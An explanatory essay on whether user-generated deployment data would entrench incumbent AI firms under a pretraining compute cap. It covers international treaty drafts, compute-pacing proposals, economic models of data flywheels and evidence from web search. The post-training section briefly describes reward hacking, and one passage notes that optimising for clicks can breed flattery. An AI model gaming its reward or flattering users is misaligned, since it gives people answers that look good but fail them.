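# Deployment data as an advantage for established AI firms when pretraining compute is capped

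## What deployment data are and what a pretraining cap leaves open

Deployment data are the records that an AI firm collects when people use its models: conversations, ratings of answers, and logs of software agents at work. Firms with many users, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gather these records as a by-product of doing business and can train later models on them. A firm that has just built its first model has few or none.

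Deployment data may create a loop called the data flywheel, in which users produce data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. This loop matters for AI policy because several groups want a legal limit on training computation. If the limit covered only the first and usually largest stage of training, established firms (incumbents) and newcomers (entrants) could build first-stage models of about the same size. Much would then depend on what each firm did next, including how it used deployment data.

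### How a firm makes a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The first stage of training, pretraining, sets these parameters. The training program feeds the network text from web pages, books and computer code, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over trillions of tokens.

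Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token. Training a network with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOPs. Policy drafts usually express their limits in this unit.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a lot but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything a firm does to the model's parameters after pretraining.

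The simplest kind of post-training is imitation. The firm collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers token by token, as in pretraining. The answers can come from paid writers, another model, or users who fixed a poor draft.

Good answers are much harder to write than to recognise, so firms also train on preferences. A person sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices the firm trains a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. The firm fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher, people pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Firms usually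 subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model. Without the penalty, training tends to find answers that score well but that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking.

The remaining method, reinforcement learning on tasks, replaces the human judge with a program or another checker. The model tries a mathematics problem or a programming job many times, the checker marks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. For this, the firm needs a supply of tasks at the right difficulty, each with a check that the model cannot easily cheat.

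### Three kinds of record, two uses

Interaction logs are the clearest example of deployment data. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to shorten a cover letter, gets four paragraphs back, and replies that the letter is still too long and shouldn't mention the degree. The log now contains a real request, an unsatisfactory answer, and the user's explanation of what was wrong with it, all without anyone asking for feedback.

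A rating is a user's deliberate judgment of an answer. For example, a student sees two answers to a chemistry question side by side and clicks the one they prefer. That click is in the form needed to train a reward model. A thumbs-down on a single answer is also a rating, but a weaker one, because it doesn't show what a better answer would have looked like.

Agent trajectories are longer. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why invoices are a cent short. The agent searches the code, opens four files, runs the tests, changes how a function rounds its result, and runs the tests again. The programmer keeps the fix and rewrites the comment above it. The trajectory contains all those steps, each tool's output, and the programmer's edit.

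A firm can use any of these records in two ways, the first of which is as prompts. The invoice problem is useful even if the firm discards the agent's work, because someone actually wanted it solved. The firm can restore the code to its earlier state and have a new model attempt the repair a hundred times, using the tests to score each attempt. A million such requests also show what people ask for and in what proportions, which a team inventing its own exercises has to guess.

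The other use of deployment data is as signals of whether an answer was good, such as a click, a complaint about length or an edit to a comment. These signals are noisier than they look, because a user who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed or may have given up. They also go stale faster than prompts do, because a reaction concerns an answer from the model version that was live at the time, and a newer version would have answered differently. On-policy data, meaning data from the same version that is in training, avoid this problem. A firm can always generate new on-policy answers to old prompts, but it then needs a person or an automated system to judge them.

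The distinction matters for entrants because they can buy signals, for example by hiring chemists to compare answers about chemistry, but it is harder to buy knowledge of which questions to show the chemists. An incumbent cannot train on everything that passes through its servers, since some customers' terms forbid it.

### What the proposed caps contain

Researchers have drafted several limits in enough detail to read clause by clause, and none of them is a cap on pretraining alone.

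*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is the bluntest proposal. Its Article II sets a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24. Between the two, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Above the Moratorium Threshold, states must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, so a firm could not go on selling a large model that it had trained before the treaty. The thresholds depend on the compute required to develop a system, and the draft has no separate rule for post-training. On a plain reading, post-training counts toward the same total, so a firm that used its whole allowance on pretraining would have no compute left to learn from its users.

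The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the early creation of superhuman AI, published a much longer draft in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, designed it for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its definition of a training run takes in "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and the list that follows names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Article IV, on training, then prohibits

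- any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and
- any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP.

Runs above 10^22 FLOP need prior approval. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same three numbers.

Article II defines post-training as any run after a model's pretraining, plus any training on a model made before the agreement. The drafters' commentary explains that they had the older models in mind when they limited post-training. Many of those models took more than 10^24 FLOP, and their weights (parameters) are often public. Nobody can stop people from using them, but a limit on later training can at least prevent large modifications. The text of Article IV, however, also applies the limit to post-training of new models.

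By the six-operations rule, a tenth of the main limit (10^23 FLOP) is still enough to train a model of 100 billion parameters on roughly 170 billion tokens, or about 80 million conversations of 2,000 tokens each. Reinforcement learning uses up the allowance faster, because the model must also generate the attempts it learns from. Neither Article II nor Article IV contains a rule for adding up successive runs, so a firm might argue that monthly runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model all comply. Inspectors might disagree. Article VIII restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", and the draft leaves many details to annexes that do not yet exist.

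For deployment data, the approval process may matter more than the numerical limit on compute. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must hand over its training code and a compute estimate, and give staff of an international technical body supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing. A firm that wanted to train on last month's conversations would therefore have to give outside officials access to them. Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem and require access logs and protections against copying to keep personal and health information from leaking.

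The agreement also limits methods. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. Article VIII restricts research that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cut the compute needed to build them, and the commentary extends this to algorithms for post-training. The technical body would sort restricted research into a monitored class and a banned class. It is less clear how these rules apply to new data. Feeding fresh logs into an approved recipe may not count as a new method, but the agreement's definition of frontier methods includes data curation and data generation. If inspectors allowed fresh logs, the rule would favour incumbents. They could repeat an old recipe on new conversations every month, while an entrant that hoped to generate data in some better way, instead of collecting it from users, would need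 permission to develop that method.

However, the drafts make pretraining cheap. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars, so money would hardly separate firms at that level. An entrant could also skip pretraining and start from an open model such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the agreement lets people keep using models that predate it and post-train them up to the limit. But the same clause would protect the incumbents' private models. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times what a newcomer could legally use. An incumbent could therefore stay ahead for years without any data from its users.

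Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a limit on training compute alone would not pause AI development, even if it were set below current practice, because training data and algorithms keep improving. MIRI's restrictions on research are an attempt to prevent this continued progress, which a pretraining cap would still allow.

Proposals from 2026 have shifted from limiting single training runs to limiting how a company divides its compute among different kinds of work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest, among other options, that American companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving customers and at least 25% to safety work whose code and results they publish. These example figures leave 5% for everything else. Such a rule would also encourage companies to serve as many people as possible, and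 so to collect more deployment data. A developer without customers would struggle to comply unless the rule exempted it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that goes to improving capabilities. Compute used to serve customers would count toward that share if the company later trains on the resulting material, even in paraphrase. In a hypothetical company disclosure, 19% of compute serves customers, with 2% of the total producing material that goes back into training. Compute used to generate or filter data would also count, so an incumbent's logs and an entrant's synthetic data would fall under the same kind of cap. No other draft discussed here treats them this way.

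Whether a company could get around this depends on what the cap covers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, exempt "narrow product development", though they would drop the exemption if it proved too hard to police. Training a chatbot on complaints about its cover letters could pass for product development, but it could also make the model better at following instructions in general. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss real capabilities work, and on that principle most training on user logs would fall under the cap.

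A pretraining cap is more permissive than any of these drafts. It limits how much computation goes into the base model but lets firms choose how much post-training to do and which methods and data to use. Firms could make more use of deployment data under a cap than under Miotti's treaty or MIRI's agreement, where training on the same logs would take up part of a small allowance or need an inspector's approval.

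### The claim in five links

The worry that such a cap would entrench incumbents is a chain of five claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. **Use yields usable data.** Logs have to contain something a firm can learn from and may lawfully train on. Ten million people asking for the same kinds of email may teach a model little more than ten thousand would.
2. **The data improve the model.** Training on the logs has to produce a model that is better for users, and better than the same effort spent on other data would have made it. Optimising for clicks can also produce flattery.
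3. **Rivals cannot get an equal substitute.** Entrants can hire experts, build synthetic tasks (training problems that people or models construct, without drawing on real use), or train on the outputs of a stronger model. If any of these works as well at a bearable price, the incumbent merely has a discount.
4. **Improvement brings more users.** People have to notice the difference and switch because of it. Price, habit and whatever assistant came with the phone may count for more.
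5. **The cap removes other ways to catch up.** An entrant with rich backers can currently hope to overtake by pretraining a larger model. A cap forbids that.

Some of these steps can hold without the others. If use yields data that improve the model and rivals have no substitute, incumbents have an advantage, whether or not anybody switches products. The advantage reinforces itself only if better models also attract users. It is a drawback of the cap, rather than something the industry would have anyway, only if the cap blocks ways of competing that entrants would otherwise have used.

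Rich incumbents also use larger pretraining runs to widen their lead over poorer rivals, which a cap would prevent. A cap could therefore make deployment data the main difference between firms and still leave a smaller gap between them than before. Showing that the cap caused a gap requires comparing it with the gap that would have existed without a cap.

### A lasting lead and a widening one

The claim that incumbents' edge will grow is much stronger than the claim that they have one, but people who talk about a data flywheel often slide from the weaker claim to the stronger one. A little arithmetic shows what the stronger claim requires.

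Suppose an incumbent starts with a lead in quality of size g. The lead attracts extra users, whose data add m × g to it. That addition attracts more users, whose data add m² × g, and so on. Here m is the product of how many users a better model attracts and how much their data improve the model. If m is below 1, the additions shrink and the lead settles at g/(1 − m), so this feedback can enlarge the lead but stop well short of creating a monopoly. With m at 0.5, for example, the incumbent ends up with twice its initial lead. If m is 1 or more, the lead keeps growing until nearly everybody uses the same product, which economists call tipping.

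The value of m is also unlikely to stay fixed, because extra data usually help less the more a firm already has. Suppose that every tenfold increase in data halves the share of answers that are bad because the firm has too little data, and that the incumbent always has ten times as much data as the entrant. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) At first the entrant fails on 20% of requests and the incumbent on 10%, a gap of ten points. Once both have ten times as much data as before, they fail on 10% and 5%, so the gap shrinks to five points even though the incumbent still has ten times as much data as the entrant.

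Two things could prevent that fading. New kinds of use could keep appearing, as they did when chatbots became agents, so that firms always have some use for which data are still scarce and valuable. Or old data could lose value as people's requests and the models change. Firms would then compete on recent data and could never accumulate enough for more data to stop helping much. An incumbent with ten times the users would keep its lead for as long as it kept those users, though the lead would not necessarily grow.

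## Economic models of firms that learn from their users

Early economic work on the market for large AI models treated the data flywheel as a minor factor. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, mainly because training such a model is expensive (they cite an estimate of over $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4) while answering one more question is cheap. A firm with many customers therefore has lower average costs than a firm with few. They noted that conversations with a chatbot can also help to train it, but judged this advantage "relatively minor" compared with the cost advantage, at least for now.

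A pretraining cap would undermine that comparison. Most of the fixed cost that Vipra and Korinek had in mind was the cost of pretraining, which is small under a limit as low as MIRI's. User data could be exactly as weak a force as they thought and still outweigh the cost advantage, because the cost advantage would have shrunk. (Firms might respond by spending far more on post-training, which would restore some of it.)

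A year later, Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised their view in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They counted 16 developers whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, and described competition as fierce, although OpenAI still had a significant lead in users. They kept market tipping among their concerns. Their best evidence that newcomers could still enter the market was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which reached third place on the leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. They took this to show that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", a route that a cap on pretraining compute would narrow.

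These are judgements about the market as it stood, with no cap in place. Formal models can help show what would happen if data were the main difference between firms. In these models, economists specify how users choose and how firms learn, then work out who wins. The three main models disagree because their assumptions differ.

### When data make each improvement cheaper

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021), written with search engines in mind, has the most pessimistic model for entrants. Two firms offer a free service and earn money in proportion to their number of users, for example from advertising. Firm 1's share of users is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is its quality minus firm 2's, so it has half of them when the products are equally good and all of them when it leads by 1.

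The firms take turns to invest. Raising quality by an amount x costs a firm

γx²/2 + αx(1 − d),

where d is its share of users in the previous period. The first term makes large improvements disproportionately expensive for everybody. The second is a penalty for lacking data, which disappears for a firm that has just served the whole market. The number α measures how much data matter, and γ how hard it is to innovate at all.

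Prüfer and Schottmüller use α = 0.4 and γ = 1 in an illustration. With these values, a firm that considers only the current period improves its product by 0.5 − 0.4(1 − d), where d is its share of users. The improvement is 0.34 for a firm with 60% of users and 0.26 for one with 40%. The leader pulls further ahead and gains users, which lowers the cost of its next improvement.

Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that even when firms plan ahead, one firm takes the whole market from almost any starting point if the contest lasts long enough. With T periods to go, a split market can last only if Δ starts within a range narrower than 2/(1 + α/2γ)^(T/2). In the illustration, this bound is 0.13 for 30 periods and less than 0.01 for 60, out of a possible range of 2. Once the market has tipped, both firms nearly stop innovating. The loser has little reason to innovate because the winner could match any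 improvement at lower cost, and the winner knows this, so it has little reason to innovate either.

A newcomer's prospects are poor. It has no data when it makes its first investment, so it bears the full penalty, and the incumbent moves next. If its technology is no better than the incumbent's, it needs more than half the market immediately after launch to win in the long run. With better technology it can win from a smaller initial share, but Prüfer and Schottmüller stress that the technological advantage has to be substantial. They also show how a firm can use its data to gain an advantage in another market, as Google did when it used place-related searches to improve its maps. By that logic, a company new to AI models could start with useful data if it already runs a search engine or an email service.

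This result depends on quality having no upper limit. In older models of learning, such as those of aircraft makers whose costs fall with experience, the leader eventually has almost nothing left to learn, and the follower catches up as long as it keeps selling. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that a ceiling on quality would let the follower catch up in their model too. A pretraining cap might create such a ceiling. If post-training can improve a base model of a given size only so much, the incumbent will slow down as it approaches that limit while the entrant does not.

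In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, only the previous period's users count as data, so data expire after one period, whereas improvements in quality last for ever. The leading firm keeps its lead because it has already used the data to improve its product. In an extension, quality fades too, and a firm keeps only a fraction μ of it from one period to the next. Their proof of tipping still works if μ(μ + α/2γ) is greater than 1, which in the illustration means that quality must fade by less than about a tenth per period.

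For an AI firm, μ depends partly on how much of its post-training it can carry over to the next base model. A cap on pretraining compute could raise μ, since firms might replace their base models less often. The cap might therefore have opposing effects, limiting quality but making each gain below that limit last longer.

### When data raise quality up to a limit

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models a product worth s + f(N) to a user, where s is its value apart from any learning and f(N) is the value the firm has added by learning from N earlier periods of sales. The function f rises with N up to a threshold and is flat afterwards. Firms set prices every period and may sell below cost to gain users. All users have the same tastes, so in each period everyone buys from whichever firm makes the better offer.

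One firm therefore always ends up with the whole market, and the model is about which one. The entrant wins if its advantage in s is at least as large as a certain cutoff, which compares everything the two firms would learn from now on if each served everybody. Consider an incumbent that has finished learning and an entrant that is n periods behind on the same curve. The cutoff is then

(1 − δ)(v₀ + δv₁ + δ²v₂ + … + δⁿ⁻¹vₙ₋₁),

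where vⱼ is how far the entrant's learning still lags after j periods of catching up, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms give to next period's profits relative to this period's.

For example, suppose the entrant is four periods behind and each period of learning is worth 1 unit, so its product starts out 4 units worse from learning alone. If δ is 0.9, the cutoff is 0.1 × (4 + 2.7 + 1.62 + 0.73), or about 0.9. An entrant whose product is one unit better in other respects can therefore win the market, even though its product is three units worse overall at launch. It does so by selling at a loss until it catches up. Impatient firms are less willing to do this, so the cutoff rises to about 3.1 when δ is 0.5.

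The result in this example depends entirely on subsidies. If both firms' prices were fixed at zero, users would pick the product that is better today, and the entrant would need an advantage of 4 in other respects. Free chatbots are close to this case, though a newcomer can still offer higher usage limits or cheaper subscriptions if its investors will pay for them. Under a compute cap, that advantage would have to come from better algorithms or a better product rather than a larger pretraining run.

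Hagiu and Wright wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that executives are "usually wrong" when they talk as if more customers and more data must eventually drive out all competitors. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge* reproduces the passage. Their model shows one reason, which is that leaders run out of things to learn. In the model, the effect of a new training method also depends on when it arrives. Suppose that more data helps a firm only between a minimum and a maximum amount. Before either firm has reached the minimum, a method that brings both closer to it strengthens the incumbent, which will get there first. Once both firms are between the minimum and the maximum, a method that brings both closer to the maximum helps the entrant, because the incumbent has less time left to benefit from its lead.

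Everything so far concerns learning across users, in which one person's use improves the product for others. A firm can also learn about one person at a time, as when an assistant remembers that a user likes short emails. Hagiu and Wright explain in Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) that only learning across users can create a network effect from data. Learning about one user works as a switching cost, which makes existing customers hard for rivals to win over but gives the firm no advantage with people who have never used either product. This kind of learning is also less profitable for the winning firm, because forward-looking users foresee that switching will become harder and insist on a better deal at the start.

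Chatbot firms can learn from each user to serve that user better, and from all users to improve the product for everyone. The combination is more worrying than either kind of learning alone. Users who expect to stay with one assistant because it will adapt to them also want the one that other people's use will improve most. Hagiu and Wright show that this gives users a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose, even when both products are free and users can switch whenever they like. If users expect others to stay with the incumbent, an entrant can lose even when users as a group would be better off with it.

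The two models also differ on the effects of the usual remedy, making the incumbent share its data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing removes the data penalty for both firms, and with it the mechanism that makes the market tip. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data soon has less reason to pay for users now, so it cuts its subsidies, and in some cases consumers end up worse off.

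### When learning drives users away

In both of these models, a firm learns automatically from whatever users it has. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models the learning process in more detail. Each firm faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull may win money and also gives some information about that machine. In the paper, the machines are ten possible versions of a product. Each time a firm serves a user, it picks a version and sees whether the user was satisfied.

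A firm may learn from trying out a version of uncertain quality, but the user may get a bad result. In the simulations, each new user goes to whichever firm had the higher average satisfaction over its last 100 users. A firm that experiments can therefore lose users and have nobody to learn from. Aridor and colleagues call the extreme case a "death spiral".

They compared three ways of learning. A greedy firm always offers the version that looks best so far. A second firm does the same but tries a random version 5% of the time. The most sophisticated method, Thompson sampling, tries each version with about the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Without a competitor, Thompson sampling does best in the long run.

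Aridor and colleagues then gave one firm a head start of 200 users in a contest that ran for 2,000 more. When both firms used Thompson sampling, in a setting where very good and very bad versions were both common, the entrant got 0.3% of the users who arrived after it did. Without the head start, it would have expected half. When the entrant was greedy instead, its share rose to only 12%.

Part of the incumbent's advantage was its reputation, so the researchers tested the effects of data and reputation separately. In one experiment, they let the incumbent keep what it had learned from the first 200 users but erased those users from its reputation score. An entrant using Thompson sampling got 1% of the market, and a greedy entrant got 15%. When they erased the data and kept the reputation instead, the shares were 2% and 34%. Data alone were therefore enough to keep most users away from the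 entrant, at least when the incumbent was good at learning.

A firm with a head start has the market to itself at first, so it can experiment without losing users to a rival. Incumbents therefore did best by choosing Thompson sampling, an algorithm that experiments, and users were better off than when two firms started together and both experimented less. Lawmakers who wanted to weaken incumbents would have to take this benefit into account.

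These results are sensitive to how users behave. In the basic version, every user switches to the other firm as soon as its score is slightly higher. Aridor and colleagues also ran contests in which a tenth of users picked a firm at random. When both firms started at the same time and no users picked at random, the firm using Thompson sampling had 29% of users after 2,000 rounds and 30% after 10,000, with the rest going to the firm using the greedy method. With the random users added, its shares were 43% and 76%. A small group of users who ignored quality was enough to keep the better learner in the contest until what it had learned attracted other users. AI firms have such users, including people who use whatever assistant their phone or employer provides.

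These firms also differ from AI companies because they can learn only from live customers. An AI entrant can show two answers to a paid rater and discard the bad one before any customer sees it. The simulations therefore make an entrant's position look worse than it would be for a well-funded AI company.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Aridor and colleagues cite Hal Varian, who was Google's chief economist, among those who argue that diminishing returns to data weaken the feedback loop. They reply that studies of diminishing returns look at a firm learning on its own. Under competition, the amount of data a firm gets depends on how good it already is, and a firm with a better learning method also collects more informative data. A small early difference can then decide which firm wins the market.

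The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy centre sceptical of treating data as a barrier to entry, complains that empirical evidence on the subject is scant. Studies of web search have since provided some measurements of how fast the returns to data diminish. But the dispute between Varian and his critics is partly about logic, and an example with invented numbers can show where each side is right.

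Suppose a product's shortfall from perfect quality is D^(−0.3), where D is the firm's stock of data. A tenfold increase in data halves the shortfall, as in the earlier arithmetic. The incumbent starts with 100 units of data and gains 90 each period from its users. The entrant starts with 10 and gains 10 each period. For now, no users switch firms.

| Situation | Incumbent's data | Entrant's data | Quality gap | Entrant's shortfall ÷ incumbent's |
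|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| After ten periods | 1,000 | 110 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| Half of each stock goes stale every period (settled) | 180 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| The same, with 100 bought or synthetic units each (settled) | 280 | 120 | 0.05 | 1.3 |

Over ten periods, the gap in data grows from 90 units to 890, while the gap in quality falls by half. After a hundred periods, the quality gap is 0.06. This is Varian's point, and it means that growth in a firm's data is not evidence that its lead is growing.

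The last column is less favorable to entrants, because the entrant hardly improves relative to the incumbent and its shortfall is still almost twice as large. Which comparison matters depends on what people use the product for. Someone asking a single question may not notice whether an assistant fails 2% or 4% of the time. But an agent has many chances to fail during a long job. If any one mistake ruins the job, an agent that fails half as often per step can complete jobs about twice as long with the same reliability. Measured by job length, the incumbent's lead would not fade even though returns to data diminish.

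If data go stale, the incumbent's advantage stops fading in the ordinary measure too. When half of each stock loses its value every period, the incumbent's stock never exceeds 180 units and the entrant's never exceeds 20, so the quality gap settles near 0.20. Meta's experience gives some reason to take this case seriously, since it has found that fresh data work better than old data when it trains models for its chat products.

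Data from other sources have a much larger effect. If both firms also hold 100 units that they bought or generated, the gap settles near 0.05, because those units are worth far more to the firm that has little other data. Maintaining them may be expensive, because if they go stale as fast as user data, each firm has to replace 50 units a period, five times what the entrant gets from its own users.

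### When users move towards the better product

So far the incumbent has kept nine in ten users regardless of quality. Now suppose that users switch in response to quality. Let w be the quality gap at which the last user leaves the worse product. For smaller gaps, the better firm's share is 1/2 + gap/(2w), the same linear rule Prüfer and Schottmüller use. A small w means that users switch over small differences in quality.

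If two equal firms buy no data and half of all data goes stale each period, each firm settles at 100 units of data, which gives a shortfall of 0.25. If 1% of all users then move from the entrant to the incumbent, the incumbent's data eventually rise by 2% and the entrant's fall by 2%, because each firm had half the users. With an exponent of 0.3, a 2% change in data changes the shortfall by 0.6%. The incumbent's shortfall therefore falls by 0.0015 and the entrant's rises by the same amount, creating a gap of 0.003.

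The result depends on w. If w is 0.3, a gap of 0.003 attracts another 0.5% of users, who bring in another 0.25%, and so on, until the total shift levels off at twice its original size. If w is 0.1, the same gap attracts another 1.5% of users, more than the original 1%. Each round is then larger than the last, so the market tips.

The ratio of one round to the next is the m of the earlier arithmetic on leads, which can now be written out as

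m = 2 × a × u × h / w.

Here a is the exponent (0.3 in the example), u is the fraction of a firm's data that comes from its own users, and h is the remaining shortfall. A market that starts evenly divided tips when m is greater than 1. Buying data lowers m because it reduces both u and h. If each firm buys 100 units, u falls from 1 to 0.5 and h falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

An incumbent that already has most of the market needs to learn less from its users to maintain its lead. The table gives the largest w at which the incumbent's lead keeps growing, or a complete monopoly sustains itself, once the stocks of data have settled.

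| Where the market starts | No bought data | 100 bought units each |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Incumbent has 90% of users | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Incumbent has all users | 0.80 | 0.07 |

(In the bottom left case the entrant has no data, and the table treats its shortfall as 1.) Without bought data, the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. At a w of 0.5, an evenly divided market stays that way and an incumbent with 90% gradually loses its lead, but an entrant with no users can never get its first one. If both firms have 100 bought units, the entrant is no longer stuck at zero users. The market then tips only if a quality gap of about 0.07 is enough to make every user leave.

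The same formula shows where Varian disagrees with Aridor and colleagues. If data never go stale, h keeps falling as both firms learn, and m falls with it. An entrant that keeps some users will see the incumbent's lead shrink, as Varian's argument implies. But m is highest early on, when both firms still have a lot to learn. If users leave quickly, the entrant may lose all of them before diminishing returns can help it. In Aridor and colleagues' basic simulations, users respond to any difference, however small, so w is almost zero and no realistic rate of diminishing returns could have kept m below 1.

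### What a widening gap requires

The mechanism in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model can produce a gap that keeps widening, but only if data make further improvement cheaper, the improvements last, and quality is not near a ceiling. Under a pretraining cap, this depends on whether post-training can keep improving a base model of fixed size. If it can, the incumbent's lead could grow even if every log is worthless after a month.

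If the stock of data sets the level of quality instead, as in Hagiu and Wright's model and the worked example, a different set of three conditions must hold. Users must be quick to leave for a better product, a large part of what firms train on must come from their own users, and the remaining shortfall must stay large, either because data go stale or because people keep finding new uses that nobody has data for yet. All three are needed, since a low value for any one can bring m below 1. The entrant has most control over the second, because it can buy or generate training data but cannot easily change how fast people switch or how fast data age. In the example, a modest stock of bought or generated data did more to close the gap than ten periods of diminishing returns.

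## What web search and online retail show about the value of user data

Search engines were learning from their users long before chatbots existed. Economists have used some of the search engines' records to estimate roughly how much a product improves with more data and how many people switch to a product because it is better, two quantities that the formal models leave open. Research on online retail adds some evidence about which data are worth having.

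A search engine learns mainly from clicks. It ranks web pages for each query and records which ones people choose. If most people who enter the same query skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third result up. Researchers usually measure the quality of results by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which someone clicks a result.

### What one more search is worth

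Popular queries get better results than rare ones, but they may also be easier to answer, so simply comparing the two would exaggerate the value of data. Researchers avoid this problem by following the same query as searches for it accumulate. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) used the logs of two major search engines to find queries that had not appeared before. Some of these drew 1,000 to 2,000 clicks within a year, and their results improved as the clicks accumulated. *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schäfer and Sapi) reports that Yahoo's results for a keyword also improved as more users searched for it.

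Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, have the most useful estimate, because they combined internal logs from Microsoft's Bing with an experiment on users. One complication in the logs was that click-through rates tend to fall as a query ages, whatever the engine does. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the gains that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. Their parameters imply that a query with n earlier searches has a click-through rate of about

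0.181 + 0.0056 × (n^0.054 − 1)/0.054.

The exponent is so close to zero that this curve is almost a logarithm. The second search for a query adds about 0.4 percentage points to the click-through rate, and the thousandth adds less than 0.001. Each tenfold increase in searches adds between 1.4 and 2 points, at least up to 10,000. The older studies roughly agree. He et al. found a gain of about 2 points between 300 and 1,900 searches, where this curve gives 1.5. Schäfer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points between one search and 5,000, where the curve gives 6.1.

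So the value of each extra search drops very quickly, but a lead in data can still matter. In the invented example earlier, the gap in quality shrank as both firms learned. On Bing's curve, a firm with ten times as many searches stays one or two points ahead, whether the two firms have seen a query 10 and 100 times or 1,000 and 10,000 times. The gap has to close eventually, since click-through rates cannot rise for ever, but Allcott and colleagues found little sign of that in the range they could measure.

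The gap is also small. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work because they fitted the curve to new queries and extrapolated to popular ones. Their main estimate also leaves out what an engine can learn about one query from similar queries, but including it gave similar results.

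### Why rare queries matter more than common ones

Aurélien Mähl, who handles public policy for the search engine DuckDuckGo, says his company wants Google's data on unusual queries because any search engine can handle common ones, such as sending someone who types "facebook" to the right website. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports a figure that Mähl took from the American antitrust case against Google. Of the 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over seven days, 93% were typed only into Google, 4% only into Bing, and about 3% into both.

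DuckDuckGo would benefit from an order to share data, and the figure is slightly less striking than it sounds. It counts distinct phrases, so a phrase that one person typed once counts as much as "facebook". Bing may also have seen many of the missing phrases in other weeks. Still, a search engine cannot learn from clicks on a query it has never received.

Bing's curve gives a rough idea of how far a rival with less data falls behind. If Google has seen a query 1,000 times, a rival that has seen it about 110 times is 1.7 points behind, and one that has seen it only once is 4.7 points behind. A small engine has seen a huge number of queries only once, so Bing, which already has a lot of data, is a poor guide to how much a new engine would gain from more data.

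Cliqz, a small German search engine, allowed economists to test this more directly. It kept its ranking algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of user data it used. Outside assessors then rated its results and those of Google and Bing for the same queries, without being told which engine had produced them. With enough data, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. Less popular queries accounted for the overall difference in quality.

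Cliqz could collect those data without many users of its own because its browser software recorded, in anonymised form, what people searched for and clicked on at any search engine, including Google. For one experiment, Mozilla added this software to a random 1% of German downloads of its Firefox browser. An entrant can therefore sometimes learn from an incumbent's users without the incumbent's help. But good results for common queries were not enough to build a business, and Cliqz closed in 2020.

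### Longer histories and wider ranges

Total volume is a crude measure of data, because a firm can have long records about a few things or short records about many.

Under pressure from regulators, several search engines changed how long they stored their logs. Chiou and Tucker (2021), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little evidence that shorter storage made searches less accurate. This suggests that old logs add little once a firm has recent ones, which helps entrants because they don't have to match decades of history. The finding is weaker evidence on whether the volume of data matters, because an engine that deletes last year's logs still receives this year's and can keep a ranking system trained on the deleted ones.

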